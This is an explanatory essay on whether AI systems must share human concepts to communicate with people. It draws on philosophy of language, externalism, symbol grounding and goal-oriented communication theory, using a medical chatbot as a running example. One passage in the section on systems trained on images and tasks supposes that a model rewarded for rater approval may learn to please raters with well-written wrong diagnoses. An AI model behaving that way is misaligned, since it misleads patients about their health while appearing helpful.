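# Must an artificial intelligence share human concepts to communicate with people?

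## Words, concepts and the things they stand for

People and artificial intelligence (AI) systems communicate in ordinary words, at least on the surface. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI safety researchers disagree about whether people and AI systems must also share the concepts behind those words, either for the exchange to count as communication or simply for it to work. The dispute matters in practice because people now give machines instructions in everyday language, and a machine that attaches a different meaning to a word may well do something the person didn't intend.

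The question predates current chatbots. In 2015, Kaj Sotala, a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that machines might learn concepts the way people do. In the book *Making AI Intelligible* (2021, put online in 2024), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever asked whether people and AI systems can share concepts and communicate. In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argued that people and machines must align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values.

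### What a message carries

The basic vocabulary comes from the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, whose students and colleagues compiled his *Course in General Linguistics* (1916) from lecture notes after his death. On his account, a linguistic sign joins two things in the mind, the imprint of a word's sound (the signifier) and the concept the sound calls up (the signified). For the Latin word *arbor*, the signifier is the imprint of its sound and the signified is the concept of a tree. Saussure was arguing against the idea that a language is a list of names, each attached to a ready-made thing.

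Saussure's main claim about the bond between a word's sound and its concept is that it is arbitrary, resting on convention rather than resemblance. Nothing in the idea of a sister leads to the sounds of the French *sœur*, and the idea of an ox goes with *bœuf* in French and *Ochs* in German. He considered the objection that some words imitate what they mean, but thought it weak because such words are few and even they vary between languages. A dog's bark, for example, is "bow-wow" in English and "ouaoua" in French. Speakers still cannot choose signs as they please, because no individual can change a sign once a community has settled on it.

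A referent is the thing or kind in the world that a word or concept is about, such as the tree in the garden. This third term is needed because neither half of Saussure's sign is the tree itself.

Suppose a patient types "I have a rash" to a medical chatbot. The chatbot receives only a string of characters, the written form of the signifier. Because the bond between signifier and signified is arbitrary, the chatbot cannot recover the patient's concept from the letters and has to supply a signified from its own resources. The patient has to do the same with the reply. The signifier-signified problem is that a message carries only the signifier, so each receiver must supply the signified. Two parties can therefore use the same word for some time without trouble while each attaches a different concept to it.

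Pointing at a thing may not settle what a word means. Rane and colleagues retell a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean a stage in a rabbit's life or a still-attached part of a rabbit, and everything the linguist can observe fits all of these. Similarly, if a patient sent a photograph of the affected leg, the word "rash" could refer to the colour, the patch of skin or the underlying illness.

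People also face this problem with one another, but they mostly manage to communicate. They can draw on similar bodies and upbringings, which a machine lacks.

### What the patient and the chatbot might share

Here, a concept is a mental or computational representation of a kind, property or relation, and its owner can recombine it with other concepts in thought. Recombination is the harder requirement to meet, because a system with the concepts to represent that a patient's skin is red and a plant is green must also be able to represent that the skin is green and the plant is red. A program with a canned response to the exact string "I have a rash" has no such concepts.

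But "sharing a concept" is ambiguous, and philosophers of mind distinguish at least three things that the patient and the chatbot might have in common.

The patient's concept and the chatbot's might share a referent, meaning that both are about the same skin condition. This is not trivial, because if a program's internal states tracked only which words tend to follow "rash" in English sentences, one could argue that those states were about the word and not the skin condition.

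They might also share the way the referent is presented in thought. For example, people knew Venus as the evening star and as the morning star before anyone realised that these were one planet. Suppose the patient complained last week of "a mark under my watch strap" and today reports "a rash on my wrist", meaning the same patch of skin. A chatbot that treats these as separate complaints has the right referent both times, but it will still misread the message "it's spreading" because it can't tell that the new complaint continues the old one. Two concepts present their referent in the same way when the person who has them takes it as obvious, without further reasoning, that both are about the same thing. That test applies within a single mind, and further argument is needed to say what it would mean for two minds to pass it together.

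A conception is the body of beliefs, examples and associations that one party attaches to a concept. The patient's conception of a rash may include the itch, a childhood bout of measles and a worry about infecting the family. The chatbot's may include hundreds of causes and treatments but not the itch. That gap is wide, but some gap is normal. A dermatologist's conception of a rash differs enormously from a patient's, yet they talk about rashes every day. Rane and colleagues make the same point with an apple, which one person pictures as red and sweet and another as green and tart without any harm to the conversation.

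Sharing a concept should not require identical conceptions, because hardly any two people would meet that standard. It is an open question how far conceptions can differ before two parties stop understanding each other. A chatbot is a strange case because it has a great deal of textbook knowledge but no experience of having skin.

### Grounding, common ground and human models

Symbol grounding means connecting words to things by some means other than more words. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Someone who already has a first language might just manage it by using their knowledge of the world, as codebreakers sometimes do with dead languages. Someone with no first language would move endlessly from one meaningless symbol to another. Harnad proposed tying a set of elementary words to sensory representations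 that pick out members of a category, then defining the remaining words by descriptions of the form "An X is a Y that is Z".

Common ground sounds similar and is a different matter. It is what the partners in a conversation take each other to know and to have agreed, so it connects speakers with each other and not words with things. Paul Grice, a philosopher of language, introduced the term into the study of conversation in lectures he gave in 1967, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*. Private beliefs that happen to match are not enough for it. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Ken and Maggy each believe that they are meeting at noon, and this becomes common ground only when the belief is mutual, so that each can count on the other's having it. The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*,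 held that people cannot even begin to coordinate on what they are talking about without assuming a vast amount of common ground. (Their "grounding" is the work of building it up, which has little to do with Harnad's.)

A human model is a system's representation of how people think, what they know and what they want. The AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant used the term in *Thoughts on Human Models* for models of human values and preferences that a machine learns from what people say, do or approve of, and for models or imitations of other parts of human thinking. Human models range in scope from a chatbot's record that a patient is anxious and unfamiliar with medical terms to an exhaustive model that would aim to cover the whole mind.

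A shared core is a limited set of concepts that both parties understand similarly enough to build other meanings from. For example, if a patient and a chatbot both have the concepts *skin*, *red*, *patch* and *itch*, the patient can use them to explain *rash* when the chatbot lacks that concept.

### Three questions in one

"Must an AI share human concepts to communicate with people?" runs together questions that could have different answers:

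- Is sharing concepts necessary for any communication at all?
- Is it necessary for efficient communication?
- Is it necessary for instructions that the machine carries out as the person meant them?

Whether communication is possible without shared concepts depends partly on what counts as communication. Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, starts from a broad sense common in biology, in which communication is an exchange of information that is the purpose of both the sending and the receiving. In this sense, people and chatbots trivially communicate. They did so even in the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that played a psychiatrist by spotting keywords. If a user mentioned a mother, ELIZA might reply "Tell me more about your family". A medical ELIZA could respond to the word "rash" with "How long have you had it?", a sensible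 question, and a doctor reading the transcript later might learn something from the answer. Yet nothing in the program would stand for skin, and the patient might not notice. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it.

Linguists and philosophers who follow Grice define communication more narrowly, requiring the receiver to recognise an intention that the sender displays openly. In Bonard's adaptation of one of Grice's cases, a man who secretly leaves Merel's handkerchief near a murder scene may get the detective to believe that Merel did it, but he has not told the detective anything. He would be telling the detective if he looked him in the eye and threw the handkerchief down. By this standard a shared concept of a rash would not be sufficient for communication, whether or not it is necessary. Someone who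 types "I have a rash" to a medical service is asking for help, though the words themselves contain no request.

People can communicate without sharing a particular concept, but it takes more words. In an example from Bonard, Adrien asks whether Joe brought beer to the party, and Pauline answers, "He forgot his wallet." Those four words are enough for a listener who knows what wallets are for. A listener who did not know could still get the message after some explanation about money and shops. Similarly, a patient whose chatbot has no concept of a rash could write that some itchy red patches have come up on one leg since Sunday. How much efficient communication requires a shared concept is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on what else the two parties share, because the longer description has to use concepts too.

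A mismatch can do real damage when a person gives instructions. Suppose the patient writes, "Book me an appointment if the rash gets serious." The chatbot acknowledges this in perfect English, then judges how serious the rash is by how much skin it covers. That criterion may match the patient's idea of *serious* in every case they have discussed, but it fails when a scatter of tiny spots signals a dangerous infection. Nothing in the conversation would have revealed the difference, which appears only when the chatbot has to decide whether to book the appointment.

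Sotala (2015) raised a worry of this kind about concepts such as well-being and rights, which have no explicit formal definition but which an autonomous system may have to act on. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, goes further and claims that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment, which means reliably making a machine act in line with human values. If LaCroix is right, anything needed for linguistic communication is also needed for robust alignment.

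These questions also call for different evidence. One good example would be enough to show that some communication is possible without shared concepts, and ELIZA is arguably such an example if "communication" is understood broadly. But ELIZA is very weak evidence about whether anyone should let such a program decide when to call a doctor.

### Enough, nothing or nearly everything

One practical proposal is that people and a machine can communicate if they share enough concepts, even if the machine lacks a complete model of the human mind. The medical chatbot would need a decent understanding of skin, itching, time and getting worse, and perhaps of worry, but not of unrelated matters such as the patient's marriage. The patient and the chatbot could then use the concepts they share to define missing ones and correct misunderstandings.

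The forum post *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* suggests that the content a word evokes in one person's mind somehow matches the content it evokes in others', and calls such content "interoperable". The proposal relies on this relation. Interoperable parts have to fit together, but they need not be copies, so the proposal still has to specify which concepts belong in the core and how closely they must fit. The second question may be the harder one. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) pictures human and machine concepts as two overlapping spaces, and predicts that even the concepts in the overlap would differ on careful inspection.

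This proposal falls between two rival views. One holds that the two parties need share nothing, because they could get what they want from each other by trial and feedback. A patient whose rash clears up has little reason to care what the machine's internal states were about. The other holds that they must share nearly everything. Another forum post, *the overlooked necessity of complete semantic representation*, states this view plainly, calling for AI systems that share "the full spectrum of human meaning". The post is slight, but there is a serious argument for something like it. Whether a rash counts as serious depends on pain, on work, on whether there is a baby in the house and on how people feel about dying, and it is hard to say in advance which of these a chatbot could safely do without.

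The three positions predict different results when one of two parties working together loses some concepts. If the two need not share any concepts, their work should recover with enough trial and error. If they must share nearly all of them, the work should start to go wrong almost at once. The intermediate position predicts longer conversations and a fair number of corrections, with outright failure only when the loss reaches the core concepts.

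## What two parties must share to understand each other

Some philosophers have proposed that a speaker and a hearer need the same concepts to understand each other. Others have proposed that they need only similar concepts, or only words that refer to the same things. Some hold that the two can start without a common language if they agree on enough about the world. Nearly all of this work is about conversation between people, but each proposal can also be applied to a patient who types "I have a rash" to a chatbot.

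### The same concepts

The simplest argument starts from the fact that people do get through to each other. Its conclusion is the publicity principle, which holds that different people can have the same thoughts. Onofri (2017), in *The Publicity of Thought*, defends the principle, and the philosopher Jesse Prinz has argued in a similar way that concepts must be shareable. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

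1. If a speaker succeeds in telling a hearer something, the hearer ends up entertaining the thought that the speaker expressed.
2. Speakers often succeed.
3. Thoughts consist of concepts.
4. So speakers and hearers often have the same concepts.

(Onofri takes no side on whether thoughts consist of concepts, though Prinz and many others think they do.) If the argument is sound, a chatbot that lacks the concept *rash* cannot understand the patient's message, even if its reply is sensible.

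It is hard to say when two thoughts are the same. Philosophers usually use Gottlob Frege's test, which counts two thoughts as different if someone can rationally accept one while rejecting the other. An astronomer who doesn't know that the evening star is the morning star can believe that one is bright and the other isn't, so her two thoughts differ even though both are about Venus. The philosopher Richard Heck used this test to argue against publicity. In a version of Heck's case that Onofri discusses, Rose and Al look at a bottle from opposite sides. Rose says, "That bottle is half-empty," and Al understands her. But if Al walked round to Rose's side, he might not recognise the bottle, and might deny that "this one" is half-empty. By Frege's test, Al's thoughts from the two sides differ. If the thought from Rose's side is the one she expressed, Al understood her while thinking a different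 thought.

Duhau Girola (2012), in *The Myth of Concept Publicity*, accepts this kind of result and gives up publicity, arguing that a theory of concepts must explain cases like the astronomer's. Onofri tries to keep both publicity and the explanation, by counting two thoughts as the same when their thinkers know that the thoughts have the same referent. Al and Rose know that they are both looking at that bottle, so they share a thought, while Al's later thought from the other side has no such connection to Rose's. Bourdoncle (2022), in *Shareability of thought and Frege's constraint*, objects that this account still fails Frege's test, and proposes a modification.

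On Onofri's version, sharing a concept is much easier than the phrase "the same concept" suggests. A patient and a chatbot can have very different conceptions of rashes and still share a thought about them, because sharing it depends on the relation between the two in the exchange. But both must have knowledge, and whether a chatbot knows anything is disputed.

### Similar concepts

Perhaps two parties can communicate if their concepts overlap enough, even if they aren't identical. A patient's idea of a rash, for example, overlaps a good deal with a dermatologist's. On this view, understanding comes in degrees, and people understand each other well enough because their concepts of everyday things are mostly alike, though never quite the same.

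The answer that similar concepts are enough appeals particularly to meaning holists, who think the meanings of all the words in a language depend on one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014), the usual versions of holism define a word's meaning by all the beliefs or inferences that a speaker would express with it. Someone who learns that there are four elephants in the Seattle zoo would then change what she means by "elephant", and two people who disagreed about anything would mean different things by every word. If understanding required identical meanings, only people who already agreed about everything could understand each other, and they would have no information to exchange. The entry also lists theories that define a word's meaning by its distribution in a body of text as a route to holism. Philosophers typically associate these theories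 with large language models. A holist who wants to say that people can understand chatbots, or each other, therefore has to hold that similarity is enough.

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore argued that having similar concepts isn't enough for two people to understand each other. In *Are Concepts Public?*, Lalumera (2005) reconstructs their main objection as a dilemma. Suppose a patient and a dermatologist have similar concepts of a rash because both believe that rashes are red and itch. They can share those beliefs only if they share the concepts *red* and *itch*. If their concepts of red and itching are identical, then the similarity depends on identical concepts after all. If those concepts are merely similar, that similarity also needs explaining, and the explanation will bring in further concepts.

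Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, add that similar concepts could not replace identical ones even if someone managed to define similarity. If Nixon is comatose on his deathbed, his state is quite similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is still false. Things are always similar in some respect, and it can matter a great deal which one. A landscape with a hungry tiger in it, for example, may look very like one without. Likewise, a chatbot that groups a scatter of tiny spots with prickly heat might miss the infection they may signal, even if it agrees with a dermatologist about nearly everything else.

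The dilemma has decent answers. Lalumera denies that concepts must consist of beliefs, which are themselves made of concepts. People sort things partly by features, images and stored perceptions that are more basic than concepts, and two people with similar eyes can overlap in these without first agreeing on a vocabulary. This answer is less useful for a chatbot that has only processed text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another answer, which treats two people's beliefs as the same when the same facts would make them true, then counts how many such beliefs they share. This answer relies on shared referents to define similarity.

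Context can also narrow what two parties must agree on. When someone offers a guest sugar for their coffee, both need to know that sugar is sweet, but their beliefs about sugar cane hardly matter. Similarly, the patient and the chatbot might need to agree only on what is relevant to today's appointment. But as the encyclopedia points out, two people in one conversation may differ over which beliefs are relevant. The patient, for example, doesn't know that the tiny spots matter.

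Prinz and Andy Clark, another philosopher of mind, reply to Fodor that a theory of concepts has to explain coordinated behaviour, such as why people point to the same animal when they use the word "mule", and that similar concepts are enough to explain this. Lalumera agrees but thinks they must also explain why different people's concepts are similar. Her explanation is that people start out with concepts of the same things and gradually come to have similar information by talking about them. On this view, similarity is largely a result of communication rather than a condition for it. That would favour a system trained on an enormous amount of human conversation, but it doesn't settle the worry about which respects the concepts must be similar in. Researchers can measure overall similarity between models and people, but a model can score high on average and still differ from people in the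 one respect that a patient needs.

### The same referent

On Lalumera's account, two parties need to share only referents to begin communicating. If two people each have some way of keeping track of the Eiffel Tower, they can talk about it, even if one pictures it lit up at night and the other knows only that it is in Paris. A defender could argue that the truth of a message depends on its referents, so a hearer who assigns the right referents knows what would make it true, and that understanding requires nothing more.

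The philosopher Brian Loar described a case that counts against the last step. Smith and Jones have been talking about a man they see on the train every morning. The same man is being interviewed on television, but neither of them realises it is him. Smith says, "He is a stockbroker," meaning the man on television. Jones takes him to mean the man on the train. Jones has picked out the right person but has still misunderstood Smith. According to Onofri, this is because neither of them knows that they are talking about the same man.

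A patient and a chatbot could easily end up in this position. Suppose the patient sees a patch of skin on her elbow in a mirror, doesn't realise it is the one she complained about last week, and writes, "There's one on my elbow and it's getting worse." The chatbot assumes she means last week's patch. It has identified the right patch, but only by luck, and it has missed that she now believes she has two.

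In another of Loar's cases, Paul understands the English word "arthritis" correctly. In France he learns the word "arthrite", doesn't notice that it names the same disease, and wrongly believes that one can have it in the thigh. He comes to think that he has two separate complaints in his ankles. When he tells a bilingual doctor in French about his "arthrite", the conception he attaches to that word is wrong, and the one he attaches to "arthritis" is much closer to the doctor's. Yet the doctor understands the French sentence. According to Onofri, the doctor can understand it without a matching conception because Paul defers to the doctor about what "arthrite" refers to, and the doctor knows that he does. This gives some reason to think that the chatbot and the patient can communicate about a rash, even though their conceptions of it will never match very closely.

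### Starting with no common language

The linguist in Quine's "gavagai" story shares no vocabulary with the speaker and can only observe what prompts the speaker to accept or reject a sentence. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that even further questions would not settle which translation is right, because the linguist can keep a rival translation of "gavagai" by changing how he translates other words. Since Quine also held that only behaviour could settle what a word means, he concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. The linguist will still write down "rabbit" because it is simpler, and the two will converse without trouble.

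If Quine is right, once we know how well the chatbot and the patient communicate, it makes no sense to ask whether they have the same concept. Many philosophers reject his premise that only behaviour counts. The premise is especially odd when applied to a machine, since researchers can inspect its internal states.

Donald Davidson, who adopted much of Quine's approach, thought that we could interpret a stranger without a common language, but only by assuming that she is mostly right by our own standards. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. Davidson thought it was necessary because whether a stranger accepts a sentence depends on both what she means by it and what she believes. An interpreter who knows neither can't work out one without assuming something about the other. For example, if she utters an unknown word whenever red patches appear on her arm, "rash" is a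 good guess only if she is usually right about her own arm. If Davidson is right, anyone we can interpret shares a great many of our beliefs.

In "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs" (1986), Davidson went further and denied that communication depends on a shared language that both parties learned in advance. The title is a line from Mrs Malaprop, a character in Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, who means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Audiences understand her. Davidson distinguished the hearer's prior theory, which is how the hearer is prepared to interpret the speaker, from the passing theory, which is how the hearer actually interprets her on this occasion. Only the passing theory has to be shared, and there is no rule for deriving it from the prior theory. If the patient types "I have an itchy rush on my leg", a reader can work out that "rush" means "rash" by knowing that legs get rashes, that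 rashes itch and that people mistype. Davidson's account therefore doesn't require a common language, but hearers still need to share many beliefs with the speaker.

*Making AI Intelligible* recounts a good objection from Timothy Williamson to the idea that interpreters should make as many of a speaker's beliefs true as possible. Alex thinks he can read people's characters in their faces. He looks at Bea and says that she has three particular traits. She has none of them, but a woman in New Zealand happens to have all three. To make most of Alex's beliefs true, we would have to say that he was talking about the woman in New Zealand, when he was obviously talking about Bea. Williamson proposes maximising knowledge instead of true belief, since Alex can see Bea and so knows at least that she is in front of him. Similarly, a chatbot that gives a hopelessly wrong description of a patient's rash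 hasn't thereby described somebody else's.

### Wittgenstein's lion

Davidson held that two parties must share beliefs to understand each other. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Many readers take this to mean that understanding requires a shared way of life.

On the most common reading of Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a talking lion, words get their meaning from their use in activities such as ordering food, comforting children and going to the doctor. A lion takes part in none of these, so even grammatical English from a lion would mean nothing to us. A chatbot has no body, so it doesn't take part in these activities in the ordinary way either.

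Just before his remark about the lion, Wittgenstein describes travellers who arrive in a country with strange traditions, master the language, and still cannot understand the people. This suggests a different reading, in which we might know exactly what the lion's sentences meant but not know why he said them. A chatbot might likewise interpret "I have a rash" correctly and have no idea why it matters so much to someone who is getting married tomorrow.

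Daniel Dennett disagreed with Wittgenstein's claim that we could not understand a talking lion. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991) he wrote that we could understand it with the usual effort of translation, but that it would tell us almost nothing about ordinary lions, because language would have made its mind so different from theirs. The lion is also an awkward comparison for a chatbot. Like us, a lion gets hungry and feels pain. But a chatbot acquires its words from people who were using them to complain, comfort and make appointments, and the lion's imagined language has no such source.

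### Borrowing a meaning from the community

Hilary Putnam admitted in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell them apart. Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). In his example, a man believes that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. A doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge argued that the man had a false belief about arthritis all along, not a true belief about some ailment that only he called "arthritis". If he had grown up in a community that also applied the word to aches in the thigh, he would have had a different belief, even with the same inner life.

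According to social externalism, if a person uses a public word and would accept correction from people who know better, the word's meaning in the community determines the content of the person's concept, even if the person understands it poorly. A patient who calls every itch a rash still has the concept *rash* but is wrong about rashes.

That makes concepts much easier to share, but sharing a concept guarantees less mutual understanding. Burge's patient and his doctor both have the concept *arthritis*, yet the patient wrongly believes he has arthritis in his thigh.

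### Which machines could share a concept

Could a machine borrow meanings in the same way? Putnam and Davidson both doubted that chatbots could use human language meaningfully, because they have too little contact with the things people talk about. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, writing when GPT-3 was new, used social externalism to argue that some chatbots could. GPT-3 was a language model that OpenAI had trained only to predict the next word of a text. Butlin's other example was a hypothetical medical chatbot that asks about symptoms and recommends what to do. His argument has these main steps:

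1. To understand the word "rash", a system needs a concept with the same referent as the word.
2. A system's internal states represent skin only if they have the function of carrying information about skin, and they get their functions from the job that shaped the whole system.
3. The medical chatbot's job is to find out what is wrong with the user. Since its success depends on facts about the user's body, it is likely to have states that represent skin and rashes.
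4. A next-word predictor's job is to continue texts in likely ways, for which it needs information only about words.
5. If the chatbot can also recombine its representations, they can be concepts, and their content can come from the public words that go with them.

He concludes that the chatbot could share the concept *rash*, while GPT-3 could not.

GPT-3 seemed to know facts, and it answered 64.3% of the questions on a trivia test correctly without any examples to guide it. Butlin thinks the better explanation is that it represented only which sentences are common, not the facts they describe, partly because a next-word predictor can be expected to repeat popular misconceptions. On his view, only the functions that guided a system's design or modification determine what it represents, so using GPT-3 to diagnose rashes wouldn't change what it represents.

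The requirement of free recombination is less secure. Butlin expects a useful medical chatbot to meet it, because the chatbot has to represent swelling on an ankle in one case and on an abdomen in another, and to form hypotheses such as shingles before the patient mentions them. But the author's reply in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface* allows that the representations people deliberate with might not recombine freely. It says one can still argue for a deep difference between people and current chatbots without making free recombination a condition for having concepts.

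Butlin describes three mechanisms for this borrowing, which correspond to three versions of social externalism. The first is deference. If a chatbot calls a marker-pen drawing on someone's arm a tattoo, and changes how it applies the word after the user corrects it, it has behaved as Burge's patient did. A chatbot that loses the correction when the conversation ends seems to meet this standard only in part. In the second mechanism, the chatbot treats its concept and the public word "shingles" as automatically about the same thing, so its concept joins a tradition of use. The third is tracking. A chatbot can have an internal symbol that becomes active when users report headaches, and because people mostly report headaches when they have them, the symbol tracks headaches. Similarly, a person who can't recognise a curlew by its call can track curlews by relying on a friend who can.

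None of these mechanisms requires the chatbot to have felt an itch. Some philosophers think that certain concepts, such as *pain* and *red*, are available only to those who have had the experience. Butlin doubts this, pointing out that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, certainly understood English. But Keller could still feel touch and pain. Such examples show that people can understand a language without much of the usual experience, but no human example can show that a system could understand one without any of it.

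### Systems trained on images and tasks

Most of today's chatbots fit neither of Butlin's examples. Developers still begin by training models to predict the next word, but they also train them on images and use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its outputs score. This extra training matters on Butlin's premises because he allows that later modification can give a system new functions.

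The function a model acquires depends on what its developers reward. If they score a model on whether its diagnosis agrees with a laboratory result, its success depends on the patient's skin, and it plausibly acquires a function that concerns skin. Training a model to answer questions about photographs should have a similar effect, since the right answer depends on what is in the picture. The function is less clear when developers reward answers that human raters like. It might be to help the patient or to please the rater, and a well-written wrong diagnosis can please the rater without helping the patient.

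Developers' intentions complicate things further, because Butlin ties an artefact's proper function to the performance its makers were aiming at. If a company trains a next-word predictor in order to turn it into a medical assistant, it is unclear whether even the first stage of training has a purely linguistic function. It also seems to follow that two models with identical internal numbers could represent different things because their makers had different plans. Externalists are used to consequences like this, but others will take it as a reason to look for a different theory. The question in the title of *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) remains open.

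### The octopus and the history of words

*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, makes the best-known argument that text alone is not enough for understanding. In its thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands talk through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never been on land taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting each person's replies. It then cuts the cable and takes over one side of the conversation. It manages the small talk, but then the islander on the other end reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it does not know what bears or sticks are.

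Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between linguistic forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which typically concerns something outside language. In their thought experiment, an octopus intercepts messages between two islanders, so it has access only to the forms. It might learn to answer reports of a rash with "Does it itch?" without knowing that skin exists. Bender and Koller conclude that nothing trained on form alone could learn meaning.

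The octopus story has held up poorly as a prediction about behaviour. Current chatbots can give usable advice about bears, partly because they were trained on a lot of writing by people who know about bears, while the octopus had only two people's messages. But Bender and Koller's claim about meaning doesn't depend on how good the replies are.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen answer that claim from the externalist side in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They argue that the words a language model takes in have histories connecting them to things in the world, so they are more than bare shapes, and that this may be enough for the model's own words to refer. Putnam could not pick out an elm, but his word "elm" still referred to elms, and perhaps the octopus's "bear" refers to bears for the same reason. This conflicts with Butlin's verdict on GPT-3, because Butlin holds that a word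 with the right history isn't enough if nothing in the system has the function of representing the thing.

Whether a language model can inherit a word's meaning from people depends on what that requires. Saul Kripke's theory of names, the model for explaining meaning through a word's history of use, requires people who pick up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not inherited the name. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that a language model's outputs could have meaning only if the model had the right kind of intentions, that it plausibly cannot have them, and that deference cannot take their place. A defender of Butlin could answer that a stable disposition to accept correction is enough. The disagreement is partly about human beings, since it isn't obvious how much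 a child intends when she picks up the word "rash". Even *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* allows that people can gain true beliefs and knowledge from what a model produces.

### Externalism without the human parts

*Making AI Intelligible* tries to rebuild externalism so that it applies to machines from the start. Cappelen and Dever's main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550, after which her bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie wants to know what makes "550" an assessment of her creditworthiness. If a simple program printed "5009 is a prime number" after trying every possible divisor, one could read its code and see that the output is about primes because of what the program computes. SmartCredit has about 150,000 connections, and Lucie would learn nothing from examining any of them.

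Cappelen and Dever think an output gets its content mostly from the system's history and surroundings, so looking for that content inside the system is like looking for a banknote's value in its molecules. But philosophers developed the existing externalist theories for human beings. Such a theory might explain why someone's visual experience represents a snake by saying that his ancestors evolved among dangerous snakes, and SmartCredit has no ancestors. Cappelen and Dever therefore propose keeping the structure of these theories and removing whatever is peculiar to people. Kripke's theory of names, for instance, has three parts: an event that attaches a word to a thing, a chain of people who pass the word on, and a speaker at the end of the chain. The first event may be a baptism when people are involved, and the obvious substitute for SmartCredit is its training, in which programmers scored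 it against human credit assessors' judgements in millions of old cases.

Cappelen and Dever need a way to decide how much to remove, since it is easy to remove too little or too much. They adapt Williamson's idea and recommend whichever theory of content would give us, the interpreters, the most knowledge, because we attribute content to AI systems to learn something from them. They adopt this more as a working assumption than as a proven claim. A critic could fairly object that it makes the meaning of a machine's output depend on our interests.

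Their approach does settle how to interpret the chatbot that was told to book an appointment if the rash got serious. Suppose its developers trained it on dermatologists' judgements, and it learned to judge seriousness by how much skin a rash covers. Someone who looked only at its internal states might conclude that its "not serious" means "covers little skin", which would be true of the patient's few tiny spots. If training fixes the content, "not serious" means what the dermatologists meant by it, so the chatbot has told the patient something false about her rash. On either reading, it fails to book the appointment.

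## What missing or mismatched concepts cost

A mismatched concept can lead to a missed appointment, and two bodies of theory in computer science quantify problems of this kind. One is about how many times parties with no common language must fail before they can get anything done. The other is about how much longer messages must be when the parties share a language but have different expectations about what people are likely to mean.

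The researchers were mostly thinking of machines that have to work with other machines. *Compatibility among Diversity*, Juba's overview of the first theory, mentions the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft that failed because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric. But the mathematics doesn't depend on whether the parties are machines or people.

### Communication with a goal

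Claude Shannon's information theory, founded in 1948, studies how to get a signal through a noisy channel and assumes that both ends already agree on a code. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) drops that assumption. Following philosophers such as John Dewey and Wittgenstein, it identifies the meaning of an exchange with what the exchange achieves. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a builder calls out "slab!" and his assistant brings him a slab. On this view, the assistant's understanding consists only in bringing the stone the builder calls for.

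In this model, the user wants something done, and the server might help. The user does not know which of many possible servers it is communicating with, or what language that server uses. Everything outside the two is the environment. The referee is a rule for determining, from the environment's history, whether the user has succeeded. It only defines the goal, so the user may never learn its verdict.

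In one of their main examples, a computer (the user) has to print a page on an unfamiliar printer (the server) without knowing which format the printer accepts. The referee checks the printed page. Similarly, a patient with a rash could be the user and a chatbot the server, and the referee would check whether the rash clears up.

A server is helpful if at least one way of dealing with it achieves the goal. A printer that works with somebody's computer is helpful in this sense, even if our own computer sends it gibberish.

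Sensing is the user's ability to tell whether it is making progress towards its goal. Formally, a sensing function is a yes-or-no signal that the user computes from its own observations. The signal is safe if it eventually gives "no" whenever the user is failing. It is viable if, with some server, it settles on "yes". A useful signal needs both properties, because one that is always "yes" is viable and one that is always "no" is safe, regardless of what the user observes.

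Goldreich and colleagues use an example of two printers to show how much depends on feedback. One prints each bit (a 0 or a 1) as it receives it, and the other prints the opposite bit. A computer that gets no feedback cannot work with both, because whatever prints correctly on one will come out wrong on the other. The problem is easy if the computer finds out after each bit whether the referee is satisfied. It can start by treating the printer as the first kind, then switch to sending opposite bits as soon as one comes out wrong.

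### The universal strategy

The general solution is what Goldreich and colleagues call "try and check". The user needs a list of strategies, each of which covers both what to send and how to interpret the replies. Each strategy comes with a sensing function and a grace period, which allows time to recover from earlier mistakes. The user then proceeds as follows:

1. Take the first strategy on the list, which amounts to a guess about how the server interprets messages.
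2. Act on the guess as though it were correct.
3. When the grace period is over, start checking the sensing function.
4. If it signals failure, discard the guess and go on to the next one. Otherwise, carry on.

It is fairly easy to see why this works. The user can't be stuck with a bad guess, because a safe sensing function will eventually signal failure. And somewhere on the list is a good guess whose sensing function stops signalling failure once the grace period is over, so the user will keep that one if it gets there. (If the signal is right only most of the time, the user may discard a good guess by accident, so it has to keep returning to earlier guesses.)

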